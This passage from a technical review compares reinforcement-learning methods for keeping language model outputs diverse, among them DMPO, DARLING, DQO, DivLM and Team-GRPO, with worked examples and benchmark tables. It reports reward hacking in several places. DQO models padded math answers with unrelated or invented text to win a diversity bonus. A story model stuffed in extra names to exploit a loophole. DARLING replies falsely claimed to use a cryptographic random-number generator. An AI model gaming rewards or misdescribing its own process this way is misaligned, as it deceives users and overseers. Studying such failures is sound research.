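| D | 0 | about 0% | 12.6% | −0.3 | 25.5% |

With α = 1, the new term raises A, B and C, with C raised the most because it is the least likely of the three. With α = 1/15, it raises only A, the best answer. GRPO alone would raise all three, since they all score above the group mean of 0.625. In this group, then, the term meant to preserve diversity favors the best answer more than GRPO does when α = 1/15.

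The paper is inconsistent about which setting it used. Its main text describes α between 0.8 and 1.2 and λ between 0.3 and 0.7 as optimal, but its appendix specifies α = 1/15 and λ = 2. The results listed in the appendix for that setting match the main results.

Averaging over tokens also changes the distribution that DMPO aims for. For q to match p at α = 1/15, A's average log probability would have to be 1.5 higher than B's. If both solutions had 400 tokens, the total difference would be 600, so A would be e^600 times as likely as B under the policy, although the target ratio is only 4.5 to 1. Li and colleagues' claim that perfect matching makes the policy sample in proportion to exp(R/α) therefore fails for answers longer than one token. FlowRL also divides log probabilities by length and has the same problem. DMPO's term still pulls together the probabilities of answers with equal rewards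 and equal lengths.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO mainly on ten kinds of optimization problem, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, presented as text or as pictures. The quality ratio compares a solution with one from a standard heuristic program and is zero for invalid solutions. The mathematics column shows average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Method | Pictures, valid solutions | Pictures, quality ratio | Text, quality ratio | Mathematics |
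|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 40.1% | 42.5% |
| GSPO | 57.7% | 39.7% | 41.2% | 42.1% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% | | 40.2% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 44.5% |

DMPO had the best quality ratio on both sets of problems, but each training step took about 15% longer than with GRPO. Its advantage was small on other visual reasoning tasks, where it scored 0.3 points higher than GRPO. The paper's 2.3% figure is the improvement over the untrained model.

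These results are stronger evidence that DMPO finds better solutions than that it finds more varied ones. Li and colleagues did not count how many different solutions each model found. Their main evidence for diversity is that DMPO kept improving with repeated sampling, reaching a quality ratio of 58.3% with 16 attempts, compared with 51.9% for GRPO. A model that was simply better at each attempt might show the same lead. DMPO's entropy was also lower than GRPO's, which Li and colleagues interpret as confident execution of different strategies. The length calculation suggests a simpler explanation, that the new term concentrates probability on the best answers.

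No part of the method produces the full gain alone. On the picture problems, the matching term by itself had a quality ratio of 38.5%, about the same as GRPO. Combining GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon version of the term gave 38.6%, even though that version favors the same shares. With squared error, reducing α from 1/15 to 1/20 lowered the ratio from 43.1% to 38.2%. The gain therefore depends on the choice of loss and α, and matching a reward-based distribution does not seem to be enough by itself.

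DMPO can redistribute probability only among answers that appear in the group. If the policy has stopped giving a good answer, the target assigns it no probability, so DMPO lacks the main protection that forward KL to a fixed target would offer. It also needs rewards that a program can check.

### Matching a distribution given from outside

When developers can list the possible answers and state the probability of each, they can train with cross-entropy:

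−Σ p(y) log π(y)

where p is the stated distribution. Minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing forward KL from p to the policy. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, used it to teach models to choose at random. Before training, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B each answered 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. Afterwards, the entropy of both models' answers was at least 2.28, where a perfectly uniform choice has 2.30.

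Because a full list of baby names would be impractical, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 200 names sampled from US births in 2022. Before training, each model produced between 129 and 225 different names in 1,000 attempts. After training, each produced between 442 and 490. Most of the trained models' answers were names outside the training sample. A sample of 1,000 names from the birth records contained 714 different names, so the trained models' answers were still less varied than the birth records.

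The training also made answers more varied on requests it did not include. Zhang and colleagues trained on five of six tasks, such as naming a fruit or an African country, and found higher entropy on the sixth. In synthetic biographies, the tuned model used four times as many different first names and 1.5 times as many different careers as the original model.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, address cases in which the prompt itself states the distribution. They use GRPO, but a single score for the whole group would teach it nothing, since subtracting the group mean cancels a score that every answer shares. Their "witness advantage" instead scores each answer i by how far its outcome x_i falls short of its target share among the other answers:

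A_i = 2 · (target share of x_i − share of x_i among the other K − 1 answers)

Suppose a survey question has a target of 50% agree, 30% neutral and 20% disagree, and the model gives six answers, one of them invalid. The last column shows the scores GRPO uses, after subtracting the group mean of 0.267.

| Answer | Target | Times given | Share among the other five | Score | Score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
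| Agree | 50% | 3 | 40% | 0.2 | −0.067 |
| Neutral | 30% | 1 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.333 |
| Disagree | 20% | 1 | 0% | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Invalid | 0% | 1 | 0% | 0 | −0.267 |

Before GRPO subtracts the mean, the average update follows the gradient that reduces the sum of squared differences between the policy's probabilities and the target's. Subtracting the mean slightly pushes the policy to concentrate its probability. With groups of 64, this shifts the ideal result by at most 1.6 percentage points in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

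A score's size matters for rare outcomes. When Arabi and colleagues kept only the sign of each score, training worked about as well on most distributions but failed on those with many rare outcomes, where the distance from the target ended at 0.60 instead of 0.10.

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on 80 distributions, including biased coins and several standard families from probability theory. The error in the table is the median total variation distance, minus the distance a perfect sampler would have by chance alone. The first two rows omit the family with many rare outcomes.

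| Test | Untrained | Cross-entropy | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Error on the same families, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Error on new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU accuracy | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval accuracy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy fit the familiar distributions better but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Much of this damage may have occurred because Arabi and colleagues ran the baseline with no KL penalty and a learning rate five times higher than for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues trained small adapters for at most 50 steps and, according to Arabi and colleagues, reported little change on MT-Bench.

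The error on new families remains large, and even the improvement is hard to interpret. A model trained on a single distribution had an error of 0.397 on these families, about the same as a model trained on fifteen families (0.394). But most of the single-distribution model's gain came from two of the five test families, one of which was shaped much like its training distribution, and it did worse than the untrained model on two others.

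Matching a target distribution can also require less varied answers. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and training reduced this to 4.1%. Adding an entropy bonus with no target raised the median error on the training distributions from the untrained model's 0.477 to 0.663.

In a second set of experiments, Arabi and colleagues trained on draws from urns of colored balls and on GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. They did not train on the book-preference task. In the last row, the prompt did not include the probabilities, so the model had to infer them from the country or the contents of the urn.

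| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn draws | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Survey answers | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Book preferences by demographic group | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Urns and surveys without stated probabilities | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.21 |

MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points in this experiment. The last row is the most interesting because, when the prompt states the probabilities, an ordinary random-number generator could sample answers with exactly those probabilities. However, each question had at most six options, and the method depends on sorting every answer into one of them.

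Arabi and colleagues also describe two related approaches. GAPO, by Anschel and colleagues (2025), lowers an answer's reward as its outcome becomes more common in the group, but it assumes that all valid outcomes should be equally likely. Spectrum Tuning, by Sorensen and colleagues (2026), uses no rewards and instead fine-tunes the model on samples from the desired distributions.

### Who chooses the target

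A model can match its target distribution perfectly and still give answers in proportions that users would not want. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem with baby names. A uniform target would make a very rare name as likely as a popular one, while a target based on birth records would reproduce the naming habits of one country in one year. They use the US records only as a reasonable baseline, and a novelist naming a character in Lagos, for example, would need a different one.

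The choice of target matters more when it comes from a survey, because the population surveyed determines whose opinions the model gives and how often. GlobalOpinionQA has a separate distribution for each country, so either the prompt has to name a country or the developers have to choose one. Even a well-chosen target may not suit a single conversation. If 20% of a population holds a view, a model that matches the survey will give that view as its own answer to about one user in five. This is useful for simulating respondents, but not for someone who wants to know how opinion is divided.

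Reward-based targets involve similar choices, but less visibly. In the route-planning example, changing α moves the best answer's share from 69% to 31%. The filtered model keeps the proportions the reference model learned from its training text. Soft Preference Learning with an entropy weight of 1 represents raters' preferences in proportion to how common they are, apart from any remaining influence of the reference model.

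For free-form text, Arabi and colleagues suggest representing the target distribution with example responses and using a similarity measure to compare the model's answers with them. Developers would then have to choose both the examples and the similarity measure.

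## Rewarding answers for differing in meaning: DARLING and DQO

Training can also use a similarity measure without setting a target distribution, by giving a larger reward to an answer that differs in meaning from the rest of its group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* proposes Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning (DARLING), which uses a classifier to decide which answers mean the same thing. Diversity Quality Optimization (DQO) uses embeddings instead.

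### How DARLING scores a group

DARLING changes the reward in GRPO and leaves most of the algorithm as it was:

1. Sample eight answers to a prompt.
2. Have a classifier decide, for each pair, whether the two answers mean the same.
3. Give each answer a diversity score equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it.
4. Multiply this score by the answer's quality, which comes from a reward model or a checker.
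5. Subtract the group's mean from each product and update the policy, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

For conversation, DARLING trains the classifier on 1,000 of NoveltyBench's human-labeled pairs. Its output matched the human labels on 78 of 100 held-out pairs, about as many as the benchmark's own classifier and more than GPT-4o. It accepts answers of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the benchmark's classifier.

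The paper illustrates the third step with four jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", so each differs from two of the other three and has a diversity score of 2/3. The other two differ from all the others and score 1. The table adds invented quality scores. Its last two columns show each joke's distance from the group mean, first for quality alone and then for DARLING's product of quality and diversity.

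| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Quality alone | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "bug" joke | 9 | 2/3 | 6.00 | +2 | +0.42 |
| Second "bug" joke | 8 | 2/3 | 5.33 | +1 | −0.25 |
| Third joke | 7 | 1 | 7.00 | 0 | +1.42 |
| Fourth joke | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | −3 | −1.58 |

The third joke now gets the largest increase, and the second "bug" joke becomes less likely. The fourth joke is as unusual as the third, but its quality is too low for that to help.

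DARLING multiplies the quality and diversity scores because they have different scales. If quality ranged over 20 points, adding a diversity score between 0 and 1 would have little effect, so a sum would require rescaling the scores and choosing a weight. In the DARLING paper's test, a sum of standardized scores did nearly as well as the product, with 5.23 distinct answers against 5.49. But the product, like the rewards in IPS, depends on where the quality scale has its zero. Adding 10 to all four quality scores would raise the fourth joke to +0.08 and lower the first to −1.25. If a reward model gives negative scores, the product even penalizes an unusual bad answer more than a repeated one.

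The product can also favor a wrong answer when only one answer is right. Suppose seven of eight samples give the same correct answer, with quality 9, and the eighth gives a wrong one, with quality 3. Each correct sample differs from only one of the other seven samples, so its reward is 9/7, or 1.29. The wrong sample differs from all seven, so its reward is 3. A checker that gives wrong answers zero removes this problem, but a reward model does not.

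Step 5 omits division by the standard deviation, which is meant to limit the effect of noise. If four answers get rewards of 10, 8, 8 and 6, dividing by the standard deviation gives the best one a score of +1.41. If the rewards are 8.1, 8, 8 and 7.9, the best one still scores +1.41, although a difference of a tenth of a point is probably noise in the reward model. Without division, the two scores are +2 and +0.1.

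### Results in conversation and creative writing

The DARLING paper trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using a reward model to score quality. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench, which uses 32 creative-writing prompts and ranks models by Elo rating.

| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | EQ-Bench | Distinct answers (of 10) |
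|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 636 | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 659 | 2.08 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 905 | 5.49 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** starting model | 44.6% | 17.7% | 737 | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 1,261 | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 1,531 | 4.26 |

GRPO removed 61% of the smaller model's distinct answers, while DARLING kept all of them. The larger model began with much less variety, which DARLING increased by 44%. DARLING still gave a better combination of quality and variety than GRPO or the starting model when the sampling temperature was changed. On EQ-Bench, the 8B model's advantage over models with similar ratings was greatest for originality and avoiding clichés. The smaller model scored slightly lower with DARLING than with GRPO on Arena-Hard's difficult mathematics and coding prompts (31.1% against 33.9%), but this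 difference is within the margin of error.

The count of distinct answers is only a partly independent test. NoveltyBench uses a different classifier from the one used in training, but both learned from the same human labels, so DARLING may have learned to exploit errors the two classifiers share. Some of the variety in the paper's examples is also of doubtful value. One user asked for a single store to try first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The 70B starting model replied "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several sentences of reasons. The developers count the two Bellroy replies as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

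When the user asked for a number between 1 and 100, the starting model picked 53 four times, while the DARLING model picked 53, 73, 67 and 53. Three of the DARLING model's four replies also claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random-number generator, although the model was only producing text. The examples do not include the GRPO model, so the reward model, rather than the diversity reward, may be responsible for these claims.

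### Whether diversity raised quality through exploration

DARLING's developers argue that rewarding diversity makes training explore more, and that this leads to better answers. The idea is plausible, because a policy that tries several approaches is more likely to come across a good one. But the GRPO baseline in the main table divides by the standard deviation and DARLING does not. The paper also tested the two changes separately on the 8B model:

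| Reward | Divides by standard deviation | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 points of DARLING's 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval, but adds only 0.2 distinct answers. It accounts for nearly all of the lead on Arena-Hard. The diversity reward adds about 3 points on AlpacaEval with or without the division. On Arena-Hard, it adds 9 points with the division and less than 1 without it. The reward therefore probably improved quality somewhat, but by less than the main table suggests. Its effect on variety is much clearer, though that effect also depends on dropping the division, partly because GRPO handles such rewards with a bias.

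The developers also tried replacing the classifier with a reward for unusual four-word sequences. This produced only 3.59 distinct answers but roughly matched DARLING's quality, with 53.8% on AlpacaEval and 71.9% on Arena-Hard. The result further complicates the explanation that the quality gains came mainly from exploring different meanings, because the wording reward should then have helped less.

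The math experiments provide better evidence for exploration. The developers trained two pretrained Qwen3 models on 10,000 problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A separate classifier predicted whether two solutions used the same strategy. It was trained on labels that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct assigned to solutions from eight models, and it matched those labels on 89% of held-out pairs. The table shows average results across four competition benchmarks.

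| Model | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** starting model | 15.4% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| GRPO without division | 23.5% | 53.4% |
| Wording reward | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| DARLING | 26.9% | 61.0% |
| **Qwen3-14B** starting model | 19.3% | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 32.2% | 60.0% |
| DARLING | 36.1% | 70.2% |

Here the division makes no difference to GRPO, and the wording reward does not help single attempts, so neither explains DARLING's higher pass@1. The size of the gain for the 14B model is uncertain, because the paper's text gives 1.9 points but the scores in its appendix imply 3.9. Three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so DARLING's largest lead at pass@128, 16 points on the HMMT competition, is about five problems.

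Higher scores are still only indirect evidence of exploration. When every answer in a group is correct, DARLING provides a training signal if some strategies are rarer than others, while GRPO provides none. A more direct test would count the training problems that each policy solved at least once, as He and colleagues did with theorems.

### DQO and the determinant

DARLING compares answers two at a time, with a yes-or-no verdict for each pair. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, score the variety of the whole group at once. The similarities between the K answers' embeddings, each scaled to length 1, fill a K × K matrix L, with ones on the diagonal. DQO then maximizes

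E[ Σ R(y_i) + α log det(L) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where α sets the weight of diversity and det is the determinant. For two answers with similarity s,

det(L) = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

The determinant is 1 if the answers are unrelated, 0.36 if their similarity is 0.8, and 0 if they are duplicates. It equals the squared area of the parallelogram formed by the two embeddings when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. With more answers it becomes a squared volume, and a single duplicate flattens the shape and makes the determinant zero.

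This makes the determinant stricter than average distance. Suppose four answers form two unrelated pairs of duplicates. The average distance between answers is 0.67. Four different answers, each with a similarity of 1/3 to every other, have the same average distance. But the determinant is 0 for the first group and 0.59 for the second.

Chen and colleagues tested the difference by training models to recommend a city to visit, then drawing 100 answers from each. After GRPO, the model recommended Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With a reward for average distance, it recommended four cities, but New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 answers. With the determinant, it recommended eleven cities, led by Budapest with 45. In ten draws, a user would see an average of about 1.3 different cities with GRPO, 3.1 with average distance and 4.0 with the determinant. The determinant therefore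 helped, but less than one might expect from the total of eleven cities, because seven of them came up only once.

Chen and colleagues also derive the ideal distribution over groups of answers, in which groups with better and more varied answers are more likely. An ordinary policy generally cannot produce this distribution because it draws each answer independently. Even if it splits its probability evenly between two unrelated answers, two draws will match half the time.

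The logarithm of the determinant falls to minus infinity when two answers coincide, so DQO adds 1 to each diagonal entry. For two answers, the determinant becomes 4 − s², and its logarithm is 1.39 if they are unrelated and 1.10 if they are duplicates. DQO credits each answer with the value for the full group minus the value for the group without that answer. This reduces random variation in the updates and limits each answer's diversity bonus to at most α · log(1 + K).

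### DQO's results

The main experiments used small models, with 1 billion parameters for general instructions and 1.5 billion for mathematics. Quality is a reward-model score on the Dolly instruction dataset and the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K. The diversity column shows the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten answers.

| Task and method | Diversity | Quality, one answer | Quality, best of ten |
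|---|---|---|---|
| **Dolly:** PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| DQO, α = 1 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| DQO, α = 2 | 0.82 | 5.42 | 8.69 |
| **GSM8K:** GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO, α = 1 | 0.42 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, α = 5 | 0.62 | 77.7% | 93.3% |

DQO made wording more varied on both tasks with little or no loss of quality. On GSM8K, an entropy bonus gave much of the same benefit when the model made repeated attempts, but on Dolly it lowered quality considerably. DQO added almost no training time because the matrices are tiny and the embedding model is small.

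DQO is meant to produce answers that differ in meaning, but most of its evaluation measures differences in wording. The exceptions are ratings from GPT-4o mini and a small human study with 18 prompts. People found DQO's answers more diverse than the baseline's on 17 of the 18 prompts and rated the two equal on the other. The listed human and model scores have a correlation of only about 0.4, though Chen and colleagues describe them as highly correlated. Both sets of ratings show DQO as more diverse, but they match only loosely on which prompts show the largest difference.

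### Variety that helps nobody

DQO's balance between quality and diversity depends on the amount added to the diagonal. With 0.1 instead of 1, the gap in log determinant between two unrelated answers and two duplicates grows from 0.29 to 1.75, so avoiding repetition matters six times as much. On Dolly, this raised the share of unique four-word sequences from 0.69 to 0.96, but the quality of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44. An intermediate value of 0.5 improved both measures, to 0.83 and 6.72. (These quality scores come from a separate set of results, in which the default setting scores higher than in the main comparison.)

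When a checker looks only at the final answer, a model can earn the diversity bonus more easily by adding unrelated text after its solution. Chen and colleagues used such a checker on GSM8K, and the model learned to solve the problem and then keep writing. In one example, it correctly worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about powers of 5. The extra text made the answer's embedding different from the others without affecting the reward for correctness.

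Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the answer and the prompt. The model then added material that only sounded relevant. For example, after calculating how long Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it made up and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. They then replaced the checker with a reward model that scores the whole answer. This stopped the padding but limits DQO's use in tasks where developers rely on checkers.

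In the DARLING experiments, rewarding differences in wording encouraged the same kind of padding in mathematics. DARLING's own mathematics runs also used a checker, but pass@1 improved. This is probably because its classifier learned to compare solution strategies, so irrelevant text after the answer should add little to the reward.

### Rewards for features of a story

Another approach is to reward specific kinds of variety separately. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) does this for genre, tone, style and named entities such as characters and places. A language model labels each story in a group of ten with one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy).

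For the first three features, the reward is highest when the categories are evenly represented. With ten stories and three tones, the most even split is 4, 3 and 3. If eight stories are somber, that count is 4 above the nearest count in the even split. The largest possible gap is 6, so each somber story earns 1 − 4/6, or 0.33. A lone humorous story is 2 below the nearest count and earns 1 − 2/6, or 0.67.

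Names have no fixed list of categories, so that reward depends on how many other stories use the same ones:

(1 − average share of the other stories that contain each name)^5

Suppose a story mentions Elias, who appears in four of the other nine stories, and Mara, who appears in none. On average, the two names appear in 22% of the other stories, and the reward is 0.28. Adding eight more unique names would lower the average to 4% and raise the reward to 0.80, even though Elias is still there. The model learned to exploit this loophole during training. The number of different names in a group of ten stories rose from 28 in the starting model to 62. Capping the number of names that can dilute the average lowered the count to 26 and left fewer repeated names.

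Stories also became shorter during training unless the length penalty was strong enough. The starting model's stories averaged 481 words. After training, the average was 366 and 410 words with two weaker penalties, and 484 with a stronger one. To discourage poor but unusual stories, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos add the diversity reward only if a story passes at least two of three quality checks: it follows the prompt, has a complete plot, and contains no remarks outside the story. Malformed text receives a reward of −1.

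Their full method, DivLM, has another stage before reinforcement learning. They train the pretrained model on 18 million tokens of fiction, then add back 60% of the weight changes from instruction tuning. The table shows what each part contributes for Llama-3.1-8B. Quality is the average pass rate on the three checks and a coherence test, and the feature score is the average of the four diversity rewards.

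| Method | Quality | Genres in ten stories | Feature score | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.92 | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.125 |
| DQO | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.135 |
| Feature rewards only | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.167 |
| Fiction training only | 0.74 | 2.4 | 0.57 | 0.174 |
| Fiction training, distance reward | 0.96 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 0.230 |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 3.4 | 0.71 | 0.226 |

More than half of the gain in the feature score came from the fiction, but only 11% of the stories were complete at that stage. Reinforcement learning then restored quality and added more variety. Without the fiction, the same rewards had a much smaller effect, perhaps because the instruction-tuned model rarely produced unusual stories to reinforce.

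DQO barely increased the variety of stories in this test. The comparison with DivLM is uneven because DQO started from the instruction-tuned model and had no fiction training. Training with feature rewards alone is a closer comparison, and it still did better than DQO, even on embedding distance, which it did not directly reward. But DQO mostly used settings that Chen and colleagues chose for much smaller models, so better tuning might have helped it.

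When embedding distance replaced the feature rewards, stories were as far apart as DivLM's, but the tone reward was barely higher than the starting model's (0.36 against 0.35) and the style reward was lower (0.24 against 0.29). A single measure can therefore miss some kinds of variety. Feature rewards miss any kind that developers leave out, such as how the plot ends.

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared the labeling model's judgments with people's on 100 stories. Overall agreement was 90%, but that figure includes easier judgments about quality. For genre, tone and style, the model agreed with the combined human labels 85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

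Three people then rated sets of five stories for each of 30 prompts, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave DivLM 3.9 for diversity and DQO 2.8, and rated both about 4.0 for quality. Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO, retrained on the same prompts, scored 3.0 for diversity but 1.8 for quality. Fewer than 2% of its stories were complete in the automatic evaluation. The feature score ranks the three methods in the same order as the raters' diversity scores, whereas embedding distance puts weighted DPO first. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that the raters gave less credit for differences between poor stories.

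## Why group-based reinforcement learning can cancel a diversity reward

DARLING gives an answer a larger reward for differing from the rest of its group, then subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does. Subtracting the mean does no harm when each reward depends on one answer alone, because an answer then can't affect the other rewards it is compared with. Gao and colleagues prove that it changes the objective when rewards depend on the group. An answer that makes the group more varied also raises the other answers' rewards, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its own reward.

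### Two answers of equal quality

The problem is easiest to see in a group of two. Suppose both answers have quality q = 0.8 and the reward is

R = q(1 + 2d)

where d is the distance between them, from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. If the answers differ, each earns 0.8 · 3 = 2.4. The mean is also 2.4, so both scores are zero. If the answers coincide, each earns 0.8, the mean is 0.8, and both scores are again zero. The varied pair earns three times as much as the repetitive one, but GRPO makes no update in either case.

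If the qualities differ, the better answer's score is

½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + 2d)

and the other answer's score is the same number with a minus sign. Distance can make these scores larger but cannot change which answer GRPO favors. Take two answers with qualities of 0.9 and 0.7. If they are paraphrases, with d = 0, their scores are +0.1 and −0.1. If one recommends a dog and the other a heron, with d = 1, the scores are +0.3 and −0.3. The diversity bonus therefore makes training push the weaker answer down three times as hard when it is different, and a larger bonus would push it down harder still. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help, because in a group of two it leaves only the sign of the difference.

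### The general identity

For a group of any size K, Gao and colleagues separate an answer's effect into two parts. The first, own(y), is the reward that answer y can expect for itself. The second, ext(y), is the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is in their group. Apart from a positive factor, the average update is

E[ (own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y) ]

where α depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that maximizes the group's average reward needs α = 1, so that an answer's effect on the others counts as much as its effect on itself. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the group gives α = 0. GRPO has

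α = −1/(K − 1)

because subtracting the group mean is equivalent, up to scale, to subtracting the average reward of the other answers, which is ext(y)/(K − 1) in expectation. With an ordinary reward, ext(y) is the same for every y and has no effect on the update, so all three values of α lead to the same result.

Because of the minus sign, an answer can gain credit equally well by raising its own reward or by lowering the average reward of the other answers. Gao and colleagues call this a zero-sum tournament.

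Now suppose the reward is quality plus a bonus for average distance from the other answers. Distance is mutual, so whatever an answer adds to its own bonus, it also adds to the others' bonuses in total. The true gradient counts the bonus twice, with weight 1 + 1 = 2. GRPO counts it with weight 1 − 1/(K − 1), so the share that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

| Group size | Share of the bonus that survives |
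|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 3/7 |
| Very large | approaches 1/2 |

A baseline that ignores the group keeps half of the bonus at every group size, so GRPO always keeps less than that.

### When a larger diversity weight is enough

If a third of the bonus remains, tripling its weight should make up the loss. The multiplier for a group of size K is 2(K − 1)/(K − 2), which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two.

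Gao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, using questions with four lettered options so they could read the policy directly from the model's probabilities. The options earned rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the rest of the group. The first row below shows the calculated optimum, and the others show trained policies.

| Policy | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
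|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible for this reward | 54% | 29% | 14% | 4% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4, bonus tripled | 54% | 29% | 13% | 5% |

With groups of two, the policy still put all its probability on option A even when the bonus was multiplied by five. With groups of four, tripling the bonus almost exactly reproduced the best policy.

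The multiplier is exact only if both answers in a pair get the same reward for the distance between them. When the reward multiplies quality by distance, the better answer gets more. Subtracting the group mean then adds a term that favors the better answer of each pair, especially when the two are far apart. This term is not in the true gradient, and changing the weight cannot remove it.

Gao and colleagues conclude that no choice of weight can fix this kind of reward, but their own calculations suggest that the problem is less severe for larger groups. With graded quality and embedding distance, the best weight they tried reached an average of 11% of the optimal objective for groups of two, 89% for groups of four and 96% for groups of eight.

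### Team-GRPO

Their alternative, Team-GRPO, scores an answer by how much the group's mean reward would change without it:

score = K · (mean reward of the group − mean reward of the group without this answer)

The second mean requires recalculating the rewards, because each remaining answer now has one fewer answer to be compared with. Suppose three answers recommend a dog, each with quality 0.9, and a fourth recommends a heron, with quality 0.5. The reward is q(1 + 2D), where q is an answer's quality and D is its average distance from the other three. The dog answers are identical in meaning, so each has D = 1/3, while the heron answer has D = 1.

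| Answer | Reward | GRPO score | Group mean without it | Team-GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dog answer | 1.5 | 0 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
| Heron answer | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | +2.4 |

All four rewards are equal, so GRPO gives every answer zero advantage. But without the heron answer, each dog answer would earn only 0.9, and Team-GRPO credits the heron answer with that difference. Removing a dog answer would raise the group mean, so the dog answers get negative scores.

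Removing one answer from a group of two leaves only one, so there is no distance to measure. Team-GRPO instead gives each answer the pair's total reward, minus an estimate of that total made without using the answer. In the example with two answers of quality 0.8, the total is 4.8 if they differ and 1.6 if they are the same. With an estimate of 3.2, each answer scores +1.6 if they differ and −1.6 if they are the same.

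Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward is based on pairwise distances, because it reuses the distances already computed for the reward. It would need K more calls if a judge scored the whole group. Its updates are also noisier than those of a standard group baseline. In one calculation, their variance was 1.1 to 2.1 times as high for the larger groups tested and 5.3 times as high for groups of three.

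### Matching survey answers

On GlobalOpinionQA, Gao and colleagues trained the same 9B model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult in a given country. An answer's reward is twice its share among real respondents, minus its share among the other sampled answers. On average, the group's mean reward is highest when the model matches the survey exactly. The witness advantage of Arabi and colleagues doubles the second term to account for an answer's effect on the rest of the group.

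The test covered 510 questions that were not used in training. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey's. The starting model's error was 0.197.

| Method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With groups of two, the model trained with GRPO ended up further from human opinion than the untrained model. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the GRPO model's samples gave the same answer. Team-GRPO's error was 0.40 lower than GRPO's (95% interval 0.38 to 0.43). A baseline that ignored the group had an error of 0.131, which was between the errors of GRPO and Team-GRPO.

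Larger groups helped GRPO only up to a point, as the identity predicts. If the survey shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, GRPO with groups of eight should end near 68% and 32% on the two most popular options and drop the others. Even with infinitely many samples, it would overstate the majority. The experiment is a good test of the estimators, but Gao and colleagues did not compare them with cross-entropy training on the same survey shares.

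### Open-ended answers

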